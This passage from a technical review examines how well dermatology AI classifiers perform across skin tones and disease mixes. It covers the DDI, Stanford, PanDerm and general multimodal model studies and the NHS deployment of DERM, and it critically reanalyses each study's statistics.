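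The researchers therefore repeated the test without uncommon diseases, roughly those that affect fewer than 1 person in 10,000. The overall AUROC rose to 0.74 for ModelDerm, 0.64 for DeepDerm and 0.71 for the HAM10000 network. The results by skin type, with 95% confidence intervals, were as follows.

| Classifier | Types I–II, common diseases | Types V–VI, common diseases |
|---|---|---|
| ModelDerm | 0.68 (0.58–0.77) | 0.70 (0.57–0.82) |
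| DeepDerm | 0.64 (0.54–0.75) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
| HAM10000 network | 0.75 (0.66–0.82) | 0.62 (0.47–0.77) |

ModelDerm's gap disappeared and the other two classifiers' gaps remained, although the intervals overlap because there were only 16 common cancers on dark skin. ModelDerm was trained on images of white and Asian patients, and the other two mostly on images of white patients. The pattern therefore fits the idea that training on varied skin tones helps, but the classifiers also differ in many other ways.

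The rarity of some cancers explains little of DeepDerm's loss of sensitivity on dark skin. Among common cancers alone, it flagged 30 of 42 on light skin but only 5 of 16 on dark skin. If two thirds of the cancers on light skin had been uncommon, as they were on dark skin, its sensitivity on light skin would have been about 62% instead of 69%. That estimate depends on only seven uncommon cancers, but it is far above the 23% sensitivity on dark skin.

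### Label errors by skin type

Three dermatologists judged the same photographs, and their majority vote caught 84% of the cancers on light skin and 40% of those on dark skin. (These figures come from the article's supplement. The main text gives 72% and 59%, but the article's p-value fits only the supplement's figures.) The dermatologists also flagged fewer benign lesions on dark skin, as DeepDerm did. Without the uncommon diseases, their AUROC was almost the same for both groups, 0.80 and 0.81, but their sensitivity was still 93% on light skin and 62% on dark skin.

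Daneshjou and colleagues suggest several causes, including poor colour balance, the difficulty of photographing redness on dark skin, and the shortage of dark skin in teaching materials. They do not treat the result as a measure of how dermatologists perform in general, because a doctor in a clinic can also examine the patient, ask questions and order tests.

Many training datasets take their labels from dermatologists who looked only at photographs. If such labels contained the errors seen here, 60% of the cancers on dark skin would be labelled benign, compared with 16% of those on light skin. A network trained on these labels would learn to miss the same cancers. Testing with such labels would not reveal the problem, because a classifier that copied the dermatologists exactly would get a perfect score for both skin tones.

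### Fine-tuning on DDI

Daneshjou and colleagues then fine-tuned DeepDerm and the HAM10000 network on 60% of DDI, used 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested them on the remaining 20%. Averaged over 20 random splits, DeepDerm's AUROC rose to 0.72 on light skin and 0.74 on dark skin, and the HAM10000 network's rose to 0.74 and 0.77. The gap between light and dark skin had closed, and on dark skin both networks scored higher than the dermatologists, whose AUROC was 0.62.

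The researchers conclude that a lack of diverse training data caused the gap, and add that three existing training methods meant to make networks more robust had not reduced it. But fine-tuning on DDI exposed the networks to uncommon cancers, biopsy-based labels and pictures from Stanford's clinic phones, as well as to dark skin. Fine-tuning on DDI's light-skin images alone would show how much of the improvement on dark skin came from these other factors.

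The test of the fine-tuned networks was also internal, and each split left only about ten cancers on dark skin for testing. Using 20 splits reduces the effect of chance, but they all reuse the same 48 cancers. The experiment shows that a few hundred well-labelled images can remove a gap at the hospital that supplied them, but it does not show that the improvement would carry over to another hospital.

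### Remote consultations in California

In *Closing the AI generalisation gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2025) from Google and Stanford reached a different conclusion about the main cause of errors. They tested a classifier on 2,500 cases that 22 clinics in the San Francisco Bay Area had handled through Stanford's remote consultation system. Most of the clinics provided primary care, so the cases included many rashes and infections.

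The classifier takes up to six photographs and 25 further facts, such as symptoms, age and skin type, and ranks 419 possible conditions. It was trained on 41,290 other cases. An answer counted as correct if the classifier's top three conditions included the main diagnosis of a panel of three dermatologists. Accuracy was 82.6% on an internal test, 73.6% on the Stanford cases photographed by clinicians, and 70.7% on those photographed by patients.

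Rikhye and colleagues looked for causes using logistic regression, which estimates how strongly each factor is linked to error while holding the others constant. Error was significantly associated with disease category and with case difficulty, measured by how much the panel disagreed. It had no significant association with age, sex or skin type.

This is weak evidence about dark skin, because only 63 patients had type V or VI and the skin type of 536 others was unknown. In the earlier preprint by Rikhye, Loh and colleagues (2024), accuracy on clinicians' photographs was 66.8% for types I and II and 62.3% for types V and VI (95% confidence interval 49.0% to 74.4%). Those figures are compatible with accuracy on types V and VI being anywhere from 9 points higher to 18 points lower than on types I and II. On patients' photographs, the interval for types V and VI was 34.9% to 96.8%.

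The reference diagnoses also came from dermatologists looking at photographs, not from biopsies. The panel may have made more mistakes on dark skin, as the three dermatologists did on DDI. If the classifier made the same mistakes, the study would have counted them as correct.

### Accuracy with a matched disease mix

The evidence about disease mix is stronger, because Rikhye and colleagues changed the mix and measured the effect. They selected 500 Stanford cases photographed by clinicians and 500 photographed by patients so that each condition was about as common as in the training data. They also did the reverse, matching the internal test set to Stanford's mix of diseases.

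| Test cases | With the training data's disease mix | With Stanford's disease mix |
|---|---|---|
| Internal test | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Stanford, clinicians' photographs | 83.6% | 73.6% |
| Stanford, patients' photographs | 79.1% | 70.7% |

Resampling the Stanford cases to match the disease mix in the training data raised the classifier's accuracy by 10.0 points on clinicians' photographs and 8.4 points on patients'. Dermatologists' accuracy on the same cases changed by less than 2 points, so the resampled cases were not just easier for everyone. On clinicians' photographs, the classifier then did as well as on its internal test, which suggests that the difference in disease mix explains its entire loss of accuracy there.

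The top row suggests a smaller effect. If the disease mix were the only problem, matching the internal test's mix to Stanford's should have reduced accuracy to about 73.6%, but accuracy fell only to 78.9%. By this calculation, the disease mix explains 3.7 points of the 9-point difference between the internal test and the clinicians' photographs.

The matching may have been too coarse. The researchers describe resampling their own data to match Stanford's mix across 11 broad categories, so the specific infections, for example, could still have differed. The classifier may also have done particularly badly on Stanford's images of unfamiliar conditions. The study is evidence that disease mix has an important effect, but the size of that effect depends on which set of cases the researchers adjust.

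### Four steps for adapting the classifier

Rikhye and colleagues then tried four ways to recover the lost accuracy, testing each on the same 80% of the Stanford cases. The first changes only the classifier's scores, dividing them by a "temperature" T before the usual formula turns them into probabilities. A higher T makes the probabilities less extreme. They describe fitting a separate T for each disease category on the other 20% of the Stanford cases. Separate values can change the ranking of conditions, and therefore top-three accuracy, whereas a single T cannot. The aim is similar to that of the label-shift formula, to adjust the classifier's predictions to the mix of diseases at the new clinic.

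The second step retrains the network on its existing images, resampled to match Stanford's disease mix. The third adds Stanford cases to the training data, mostly of conditions that were rare in the original data. The fourth uses the same added cases but retrains only the network's final layer, which takes far less computing.

| Method | Clinicians' photographs | Patients' photographs |
|---|---|---|
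| No adaptation | 72.6% | 69.7% |
| Adjust the scores | 76.8% | 77.8% |
| Retrain on existing images in Stanford's mix | 78.1% | 78.4% |
| Retrain with Stanford cases, chosen at random | 74.2% | 77.1% |
| Retrain with Stanford cases, mostly of rarer conditions | 83.7% | 80.2% |
| Retrain the final layer only, with the same cases | 84.8% | 83.4% |

Adjusting the scores after the last step brought accuracy to 85.9% and 84.2%. The dermatologists' figures on these cases were 77.8% and 86.8%.

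On clinicians' photographs, adding randomly chosen Stanford cases improved accuracy by 1.6 points, while adding cases of rarer conditions improved it by 11.1. Both sets came from the same clinics, phones and patients, so the difference must come mainly from the diseases. This is probably the study's best evidence that many of the errors occurred because diseases were missing from the training data.

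Retraining only the final layer worked as well as retraining the whole network, which suggests that the earlier layers already extracted the information needed to recognise the rarer conditions. The earlier layers of a classifier trained on a narrower set of images may not extract that information.

### A cancer-trained network and unfamiliar diseases

In *Disease Burden over Skin Tone*, Kunwor, Poudel and colleagues (2026) studied a more extreme change. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on HAM10000 and the ISIC 2019 images to recognise eight kinds of lesion, mostly cancers and moles. They compared it with DermLIP and MONET, which were trained on dermatology images paired with text, and with DINOv3, which was trained on general photographs.

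The researchers kept each network's weights fixed and used the network only to turn images into lists of numbers, called features. They then trained a simple linear classifier on those features for each dataset. The cancer network's classifier was therefore trained on labelled examples of the new diseases, but the network itself could not learn new visual patterns.

To measure the effect of disease, the researchers used SCIN, a collection of 6,517 ordinary photographs that mainly show conditions other than tumours, grouped into seven categories. To measure the effect of skin tone, they used DDI and took the difference between the best and worst results among its three skin-type groups. All the figures are balanced accuracies or differences between them.

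| Network | Cancer datasets, 8 classes | SCIN, 7 categories | Skin-tone gap on DDI, 2 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer network | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| DermLIP | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| MONET | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| DINOv3 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.18 |

The cancer network lost 0.41 on the unfamiliar diseases, about three times its skin-tone gap. The skin-tone gaps also had no consistent direction, since the cancer network did worst on the lightest skin and DINOv3 on the darkest. DINOv3 lost 0.16 on SCIN, less than its skin-tone gap of 0.18, which contradicts Kunwor and colleagues' conclusion that disease matters more than skin tone for all four networks.

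The columns are also on different scales. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.125 with eight classes, 0.143 with seven and 0.5 with two, so a two-class score has much less room to vary. With K classes, a simple correction is

corrected score = (balanced accuracy − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

This correction gives guessing a score of 0 and perfect performance a score of 1. The cancer network's corrected score falls by 0.49 on SCIN, from 0.57 to 0.08. The correction also doubles its skin-tone gap to 0.28, but disease still has the larger effect. The other three networks' corrected scores fall by only 0.20 to 0.22 on SCIN, and their corrected skin-tone gaps are 0.28 for DermLIP, 0.20 for MONET and 0.36 for DINOv3. For these networks, the correction removes the evidence that disease matters more.

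The skin-tone gaps are unreliable. The gap between the best and worst group can never be negative, so chance alone makes it positive. Each group had 55 to 77 test images, perhaps 17 of them malignant. If sensitivity and specificity are both around 65%, the standard error of a group's balanced accuracy is about 0.07. With three groups, the average gap between the highest and lowest would be about 1.7 times that, or roughly 0.11, even if skin tone had no effect. The observed gaps of 0.10 to 0.18 are therefore not much larger than chance would produce, but their confidence intervals extend as high as 0.31, so a large effect is also possible.

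The loss on SCIN has causes other than disease. The cancer network was trained on dermoscopic images, whereas SCIN contains ordinary photographs. The skin tones and diagnoses also differed.

Comparing the four networks on SCIN alone avoids most of these problems, because the images and categories are the same for all of them. The cancer network came last on SCIN, behind even DINOv3, which had no special training in dermatology. For each image, Kunwor and colleagues also found the ten images with the most similar features and calculated the share that had the same label. For the cancer network, this share was 42 percentage points above chance on its own cancer images but only 6 points above chance on SCIN, compared with 16 for DINOv3 and 23 for DermLIP on SCIN.

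The researchers think that training only on cancers discards visual distinctions that help to separate eczema from a fungal infection but not a melanoma from a mole. That is plausible, though the networks also differ in design and in the amount of training data. With ten labelled images per category, DermLIP reached 0.41 on SCIN, compared with 0.19 for the cancer network. A clinic with few labelled images of its own may therefore do better to start from a broadly trained network.

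### Training on equal numbers of light- and dark-skin images

If classifiers do worse on dark skin only because it is rare in the training data, training on equal numbers of light-skin and dark-skin images should remove the gap. Aggarwal (2021), in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Imaging Models in Detecting Dermatological Manifestations*, trained one network on 150 images of skin types I to III and another on 150 images of types IV to V. Each network had to tell melanoma from basal cell carcinoma in 30 test images of the skin types it had trained on. Sensitivity for melanoma was 60% for the light-skin network and 53% for the dark-skin network.

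Aggarwal concludes that networks need more images of dark skin than of light skin to do equally well. The data cannot support this, because the difference between 60% and 53% is one melanoma out of 15. Both networks were also close to guessing, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60. (The text gives the dark-skin network's average as 0.50, which does not match the separate figures.)

Shah, Sankhe and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *The Impact of Skin Tone Label Granularity on the Performance and Fairness*. They combined DDI with images from Fitzpatrick17k and trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions. They used 165 images to train each network and choose its settings, then tested it on 50 images from each of three skin-type groups. The table shows the average AUROC over 20 runs.

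| Trained on | Tested on I–II | Tested on III–IV | Tested on V–VI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types I–II | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| Types III–IV | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Types V–VI | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Equal numbers of each | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Networks trained on equal numbers did best on the darkest skin. Networks trained only on light skin did equally well on all three groups (first row), but on dark skin they scored about 0.05 lower than networks trained on dark skin, which scored 0.93. On light skin, networks trained on dark skin scored 0.08 lower than those trained on light skin. As with the handwriting of census staff and students, one group's images were easier to classify, so comparing groups without changing the training data would have missed the effect of the mismatch.

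The drops in performance may not be due to skin tone alone. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues balanced malignant and benign lesions but did not match individual diseases across skin types. The image sources also differed, with Fitzpatrick17k supplying 88% of the available images of types I and II but only 63% of those of types V and VI. The 20 runs all drew on the same 216 dark-skin images, so they are far from independent. The design is still good because it varies the skin tone of the training images while keeping their number constant.

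### A pooled estimate with errors in its data

Tjiu and Lu (2025), in *Equity and Generalizability of Artificial Intelligence for Skin-Lesion Diagnosis*, combined six studies and reported an AUROC of 0.89 for Fitzpatrick types I to III and 0.82 for types IV to VI. Their calculation of this difference is not credible, although the DDI results make a difference of 0.07 plausible.

The review describes two of the six studies incorrectly. It lists DDI as 1,850 images with an AUROC of 0.90, but the dataset has 656 images, and Daneshjou and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.67 before fine-tuning. The review also places the MIDAS study in Taiwan, although Chiou and colleagues recruited their patients at Stanford and the Cleveland Clinic. For some studies, Tjiu and Lu had to infer skin tone from indirect descriptions or from the country where the study took place. They also did not adjust for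 differences in disease, so even a correct pooled figure would not show what causes the gap.

### Measuring skin tone

All these comparisons depend on putting patients in the right group. The Fitzpatrick scale records how easily skin burns, not what colour it is. Shah, Sankhe and colleagues note that a person's type stays the same when a tan changes their skin tone, that the first version of the scale had no types for dark skin, and that its categories are still finer for light skin than for dark.

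In many studies, people assign the skin type from a photograph without meeting the patient. *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images for Fairness Auditing* (Benčević, Romić and colleagues, 2026) reports that labels from several people looking at images had 66% agreement with those of an expert who had seen the person. On this scale, 0 is chance agreement, 100% is perfect agreement, and larger disagreements count for more. The labels in DDI should be better, because two dermatologists checked the notes from an in-person visit as well as the pictures.

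Other researchers calculate skin tone from the pixels around the lesion. The usual measure is the individual typology angle, which *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images* (2025) defines as

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*) × 180/π

L* is lightness, from 0 for black to 100 for white, and b* measures how yellow or blue a colour is. Higher angles mean lighter skin. If the skin in a photograph has an L* of 70 and a b* of 15, the angle is 53°. If a slightly darker exposure of the same skin has an L* of 65 and the same b*, the angle is 45°. Kinyanjui and colleagues used a scheme in which one of the light categories runs from 48° to 55°, so the darker exposure would put the same patient in a different category.

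Skin tone estimates also depend on how the pixels are chosen. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) compares four published methods on the same ISIC images and reports strong disagreement between their results.

Benčević and colleagues checked such methods against readings from a colorimeter, a device that measures colour on the skin. They used dermoscopic images of 64 people, with roughly equal numbers of images for each skin type. The table shows how well each estimate of the angle agreed with the average of three colorimeter readings, and the last row shows how well the three readings agreed with one another.

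| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Grouping pixels by colour | 44% |
| Averaging patches of skin | 58% |
| Network trained on colorimeter readings | 94% |
| Repeated colorimeter readings | 98% |

The pixel methods therefore estimate skin tone poorly, at least for dermoscopic images. The trained network did much better on people it had not seen, but those people belonged to the same small study. Other clinics' dermoscopes could reduce its accuracy, as they do for disease classifiers. Some methods for reducing skin-tone gaps still rely on pixel estimates, including the one in *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025).

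Errors in measuring skin tone can hide a real accuracy gap, especially where dark skin is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have dark skin and a method labels all of them correctly, but also labels 2% of the other 990 as dark. About 30 patients are then labeled dark, but only 10 of them have dark skin. If the classifier's accuracy is 12 points lower on dark skin, the measured gap is only about 4 points. Methods that estimate skin tone from pixels can also create a false gap. They tend to label dim photographs of light skin as dark skin, and a classifier may do badly on those photographs because of the lighting.

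### Dark skin in public datasets

*A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2026) combined 29 public datasets containing more than 1.1 million images. Skin types V and VI made up 5.8% of the images, compared with 43.8% of patients at dermatology visits worldwide, by the researchers' estimate. Dermoscopic collections may be even more uneven. When Benčević and colleagues applied their networks to ISIC 2020 and MILK10k, fewer than 1% of the patients appeared to have type V or VI.

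Both figures are machine estimates. Fewer than 3% of the images in the atlas came with a Fitzpatrick type, and a model estimated the rest. Benčević and colleagues' network for predicting Fitzpatrick type tended to rate the darkest skin as nearly one type too light, so the true share of dark skin in the two dermoscopic collections may be somewhat higher. Errors of that size would not change the overall pattern.

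The atlas also shows that the range of diseases in the training data differs by skin tone. Gröger and colleagues counted how many diagnostic codes the datasets covered in each year. The range has kept growing for skin types I and II, though more slowly, and has stayed almost flat for types V and VI. A network trained on these datasets therefore gets few images of dark skin, and those images cover few kinds of disease. Adding images of common moles on dark skin would increase the number of images but not the range of diseases.

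### Labelling one dataset for both factors

In all three main studies, the mix of diseases affected how well the classifiers performed. The classifiers tested on DDI improved when the researchers removed uncommon conditions, the Google classifier improved when its test cases resembled its training cases, and the cancer network extracted little useful information from pictures of unfamiliar diseases. The studies' conclusions about skin tone conflict more than their data do. Two classifiers tested on DDI were much less sensitive on dark skin, while the other two studies had too few dark-skinned patients to rule out a substantial gap. The studies also tested different tasks, such as finding cancer among suspicious lesions and naming a rash.

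A classifier that is unbiased at one site may still be biased at another. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues trained a classifier on cases from two American states and tested it in Colombia. The largest difference in accuracy between age groups rose from 1.05 to 12.86 percentage points. The study covered age and sex but not skin type, so it only suggests by analogy that the same could happen with skin tone.

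To look for the cause, Schrouff and colleagues first compared the patients' ages and sexes. They then weighted the cases so that age and sex matched, and compared the diseases. Finally, they weighted the cases to match disease as well, and compared the images. The balance of men and women had not changed, but the Colombian patients were older, three conditions differed in frequency even among patients of the same age and sex, and the images differed even for the same condition.

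The same procedure could separate skin tone from disease if one dataset recorded both reliably and included enough patients with each combination. It would also show whether the two effects interact. Imagine that a classifier had these accuracies:

| | Familiar disease | Unfamiliar disease |
|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 80% | 50% |
| Dark skin | 75% | 30% |

The classifier scores 5 points lower on dark skin for the familiar disease and 20 points lower for the unfamiliar one, so the effect of skin tone depends on the disease. A study like DDI, with closely matched and mostly familiar diseases, would therefore show a smaller gap than a study of unfamiliar diseases. Kunwor and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test for this because DDI and SCIN use different sets of labels.

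Such a dataset would have to be much larger than DDI. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 70% sensitivity, the number of cancers needed in each skin-tone group is about

n = 7.84 × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.10² ≈ 290

The factor 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. Testing whether a gap is 10 points wider for one disease than for another takes about twice as many cases in each of the four combinations of skin tone and disease. DDI has 48 cancers on dark skin, 16 of them of common types.

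## Comparisons with doctors and results from clinical use

A classifier's accuracy can fall at a new clinic because its training did not prepare it for the images there, or because the cases are harder for anyone to diagnose. Having doctors diagnose the same cases helps to distinguish these explanations. Suppose a classifier's accuracy drops from 85% at the old clinic to 70% at the new one. If doctors score 80% on both sets of cases, the problem is with the classifier. If the doctors' accuracy also drops 15 points, from 80% to 65%, harder cases could explain the whole loss.

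A comparison between a classifier and doctors must test both on the same cases, because doctors' scores vary widely between studies. *Prospective Evidence on Artificial Intelligence−Assisted Melanoma Diagnostics*, a 2026 review, covers nine studies that measured dermatologists' sensitivity for melanoma, which ranged from 41.8% to 96.6%.

Doctors are an imperfect standard for judging classifiers, since they also learn from a limited range of patients. Like the classifiers, the dermatologists who judged the DDI photographs missed more cancers on dark skin. When both fail on the same images, the images may be hard, or both may have seen too few like them. The comparison is clearer when classifiers do much worse than doctors. In the 2019 ISIC challenge, experts recognised diseases unfamiliar to the algorithms far more often than the algorithms did.

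### How PanDerm learns

Training a CNN only on labelled lesions does little to preserve information that doesn't help separate the diseases on its list. In *A Multimodal Vision Foundation Model for Clinical Dermatology*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead began by training PanDerm on 2.1 million skin images without diagnoses.

In this first stage, the training program hides part of each image. PanDerm, a transformer, turns the visible patches into features, and a second network uses these to predict the features that an existing CLIP model produces for the hidden patches. To support these predictions, PanDerm has to learn how skin and lesions usually look, whatever the diagnosis. Developers then train it on labelled images for a particular task. Yan and colleagues report that PanDerm often matched other models when trained on a tenth of the labelled images.

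The images are less varied than their number suggests. More than 400,000 are small crops from whole-body photographs of just 193 Australians. At least 92% of the 384,441 dermoscopic images came from Australia and New Zealand. Pretraining on unlabelled images makes it easier to cover more kinds of skin and disease, but only those present in the collection.

### PanDerm against 652 doctors

Anriot, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared PanDerm with doctors in *Limits of Artificial Intelligence Models for Skin Cancer Diagnosis in Realistic Settings*. Several of PanDerm's developers took part in the study. The test used 1,117 cases, each with a dermoscopic image, at least one ordinary photograph, and details of the patient and the lesion. According to The ASCO Post's *Expert Dermatologists Outperform AI Foundation Models in Real-World Skin Cancer Diagnosis*, the researchers deliberately included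 uncommon and difficult lesions and kept the uneven image quality of routine practice.

Luc Thomas, a senior member of the team, explains in HMP Global Learning Network's *Experienced Dermatologists Continue to Outperform Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* that he thought most earlier contests were unfair to doctors because they did not resemble a real consultation. He also wanted a test that went beyond melanomas and moles, which were the only lesions in two of the three comparisons in the 2017 Stanford study.

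The doctors and programs had to choose among nine diagnostic categories. Dermatology Times' *Real-World Study Finds Experienced Dermatologists Outperform AI in Skin Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) gives these results.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Older CNN | 56.7% |
| Doctors with under 1 year's experience | 59.1% |
| All doctors | 65.9% |
| PanDerm with photographs and patient details | 66.3% |
| PanDerm with dermoscopic images only | 72.2% |
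| Doctors with over 10 years' experience | 74.2% |

The image-only PanDerm scored higher than doctors with under three years' experience, matched those with three to ten, and did significantly worse than those with more than ten. The older CNN did worse than beginners. PanDerm scored 15.5 points higher than the CNN on the same cases, so the difficulty of the cases can't fully explain the CNN's low score. The comparison doesn't show whether the cause was unfamiliar images, diseases missing from the CNN's training data, or its design.

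PanDerm separated malignant from benign lesions better than the doctors did, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82 compared with 0.65 and a specificity of 94% compared with 65%. These figures imply a sensitivity of about 70% for PanDerm, which means it missed roughly three cancers in ten at that threshold, and 65% for the doctors. The doctors' implied sensitivity is hard to reconcile with Dermatology Times' statement that they were more sensitive than the AI. Both news reports say that the most experienced doctors had the highest sensitivity.

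The version of PanDerm that received photographs and patient details lost 5.9 points of accuracy. Anriot and colleagues attribute part of this loss to distribution shift, because the clinical photographs were more complex than those in PanDerm's training data. This is plausible, since a network combines its inputs in the way that worked during training, whereas a doctor can disregard an unhelpful photograph. But the photographs and patient details were added together, so a version with only the details added would be needed to show which addition lowered accuracy.

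Both versions also missed some of the same cancers. The researchers point to acral melanoma, which grows on the palms or soles or under the nails and seems to have been too rare in the training images. The two versions share their pretraining, so a gap in those images would affect both. Most of the doctors in the test were French, and most of the patients had European ancestry. Acral melanoma accounts for a larger share of melanomas in people with dark skin, but the test provided little evidence about how well either version works for them.

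### General multimodal models and patients' own photographs

Developers of models such as Gemini and Claude have disclosed no training specifically for dermatology, but anyone can send these models a picture of a rash. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (Dolphin and Knowles, 2026) tested three cheap or mid-priced models on 78 cases from SCIN, the collection of ordinary photographs that Kunwor and colleagues also used. Stronger models were already available, so the results are a lower limit on what such systems can do.

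Three dermatologists had each given up to three possible diagnoses per case, but no biopsy had confirmed them, so Dolphin and Knowles measured how well the answers agreed. They combined two dermatologists' answers into a reference, then compared the third dermatologist's answers and the model's with it. The model could give only as many diagnoses as the third dermatologist had given. Repeating this with each dermatologist as the third produced 234 comparisons. In the table, each model's first figure is for photographs alone, and its second is for photographs with details such as age, symptoms and how long the problem had lasted.

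| | Dermatologist | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnosis matches either colleague | 74.4% | 68.4%, 64.5% | 56.8%, 64.1% | 55.1%, 53.0% |
| First diagnosis matches the colleagues' joint first choice | 28.6% | 29.1%, 25.1% | 21.8%, 22.6% | 17.1%, 22.2% |

On the stricter measure, Gemini did as well as a dermatologist when given only photographs. But the dermatologists agreed with the joint first choice less than a third of the time, partly because the selection method favoured uncertain cases. Matching that figure doesn't show that Gemini is right as often as a dermatologist. The scoring also understates Claude's agreement, since about a tenth of its diagnoses did not fit SCIN's list of conditions and counted as wrong.

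Adding patient details improved Claude's results on all four of the study's measures and worsened Gemini's on all four. The changes are small, and the study had few cases. Gemini's loss of 3.9 points on the looser measure is 9 of 234 comparisons, with three comparisons per case. The result supports testing a model with the information it will receive in use, but it isn't evidence that patient details generally do harm.

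The models' confidence was a poor guide to their errors. Of the diagnoses that Gemini rated five out of five for confidence, 67% matched one listed by at least one dermatologist, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini. The models' confidence in their first diagnosis correlated only weakly (0.05 to 0.18) with how easy or hard the dermatologists found the case, so a clinic could not rely on such a model to pass difficult cases to a doctor.

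Nearly a quarter of the 78 patients reported skin type V or VI, too few for a useful comparison. In *Performance Evaluation of ChatGPT-4o in Dermatological Diagnoses Across Fitzpatrick Skin Types*, Housley, Samia and Motaparthi (2025) tested GPT-4o on 324 images with biopsy results. Its sensitivity and specificity for melanoma were both lower on skin types III to VI than on types I and II. Lower scores overall, like those DeepDerm gave on dark skin in DDI, can't explain this result, because they would have raised specificity. Differences in the type or site of the melanomas could still explain it.

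### Doctors who see a model's answer

In clinics, a model usually advises a doctor. Yan and colleagues asked 41 clinicians to classify dermoscopic images into seven categories, with and without probabilities from the model PanDerm. The probabilities raised the clinicians' accuracy from 69% to 80%. The least skilled clinicians gained 17 percentage points and the most skilled gained 6.

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh, Badri and colleagues had dermatologists and primary-care doctors diagnose photographs, first alone and then with a deep-learning system's suggestions. Working alone, both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The suggestions made both groups more accurate overall but widened this gap for the primary-care doctors. The system had been designed to work equally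 well across skin tones, so the wider gap must have come from how the doctors used its suggestions.

Few studies have followed such help into clinics. Of the 11 prospective studies in the 2026 melanoma review, one measured dermatologists assisted by AI.

### DERM in English hospitals

The largest set of results from routine use is for DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics. It sorts patients whom family doctors in England's National Health Service (NHS) have referred urgently for suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the lesion through a dermoscope attached to a smartphone, and DERM labels it as benign or as one of several cancers and precancers. When a lesion has features of more than one type, DERM reports the most dangerous. Patients with only benign results can leave the urgent pathway, and a dermatologist reviews the others. Skin Analytics (2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts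 (the organisations that run hospitals) use DERM and that it has assessed more than 250,000 patients.

The procedure prevents some kinds of distribution shift. Trained staff take the pictures with approved equipment and exclude lesions that are ulcerated, obscured by hair or tattoos, or on the palms or soles. About a quarter of lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible, according to company data in *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) by NICE, which advises the NHS on which treatments and devices to use. DERM's accuracy figures do not apply to those lesions.

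Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology*, followed the use of DERM in Birmingham and West Suffolk. Skin Analytics, whose staff were among the researchers, replaced version A with version B during the study.

| Version and site | Cancers labelled as cancer | Benign lesions labelled benign |
|---|---|---|
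| A, Birmingham | 722 of 752 (96.0%) | 49.4% |
| A, West Suffolk | 149 of 150 (99.3%) | 40.7% |
| B, Birmingham | 178 of 180 (98.9%) | 73.4% |
| B, West Suffolk | 68 of 68 (100%) | 70.1% |

Changing the site had a modest effect, much smaller than that of updating the software from version A to version B. Version A recognised fewer benign lesions in West Suffolk than in Birmingham, a difference too large to attribute to chance, but the gap shrank to about 3 points with version B. Both hospitals used iPhones with the same dermoscope attachment, so the study tested a change of site and patients but not a major change of camera.

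The Department of Health and Social Care commissioned an outside evaluation at four sites. NIHR ARC KSS's *Evaluation of Deep Ensemble for the Recognition of Malignancy (DERM)* reports a sensitivity of 97.4% in the hospital pathways.

### False alarms on biopsied lesions

Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening*, examined the first three months of DERM's use at their hospital department in north-west England. DERM's sensitivity was 95.3%, but its specificity was 21%, far below the 70% or more that Thomas and colleagues found for version B. The hospital's findings therefore seem at first to contradict the company's.

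Most of this difference comes from the choice of lesions. Earnshaw and colleagues calculated specificity only from lesions that doctors had biopsied, which had already looked suspicious. The company's separate figures for biopsied lesions are almost the same as theirs. In *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence*, McLauchlan, Jacklin and colleagues, all affiliated with Skin Analytics, analysed lesions from 31 NHS and other clinical pathways. HealthDay's *AAD* (2026) describes a company trial of a version called DERM+.

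| Study | Run by | Sensitivity for cancer | Specificity on biopsied lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnshaw and colleagues | Hospital | 95.3% | 21% |
| McLauchlan and colleagues | Company | 96.9% to 98.1%, depending on type | 23.7% |
| DERM+ trial | Company | 93.7% to 100%, depending on type | 24.4% |

McLauchlan and colleagues found that DERM classified as benign 87.1% of the lesions that dermatologists had judged benign without a biopsy. DERM therefore classifies as benign most lesions that look harmless to a dermatologist, but few of those that look suspicious and turn out to be harmless.

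On the same suspicious lesions, the dermatologists in the hospital study had a specificity of 61%, judged by the diagnosis they listed first. They named the exact diagnosis 61.6% of the time, compared with 28.6% for DERM. Some of that gap is deliberate, because DERM reports the most dangerous possible diagnosis instead of the most likely one. The dermatologists' sensitivity was 88.5%, lower than DERM's, but they had sent all of these cancers for biopsy, including those where they listed a different diagnosis first.

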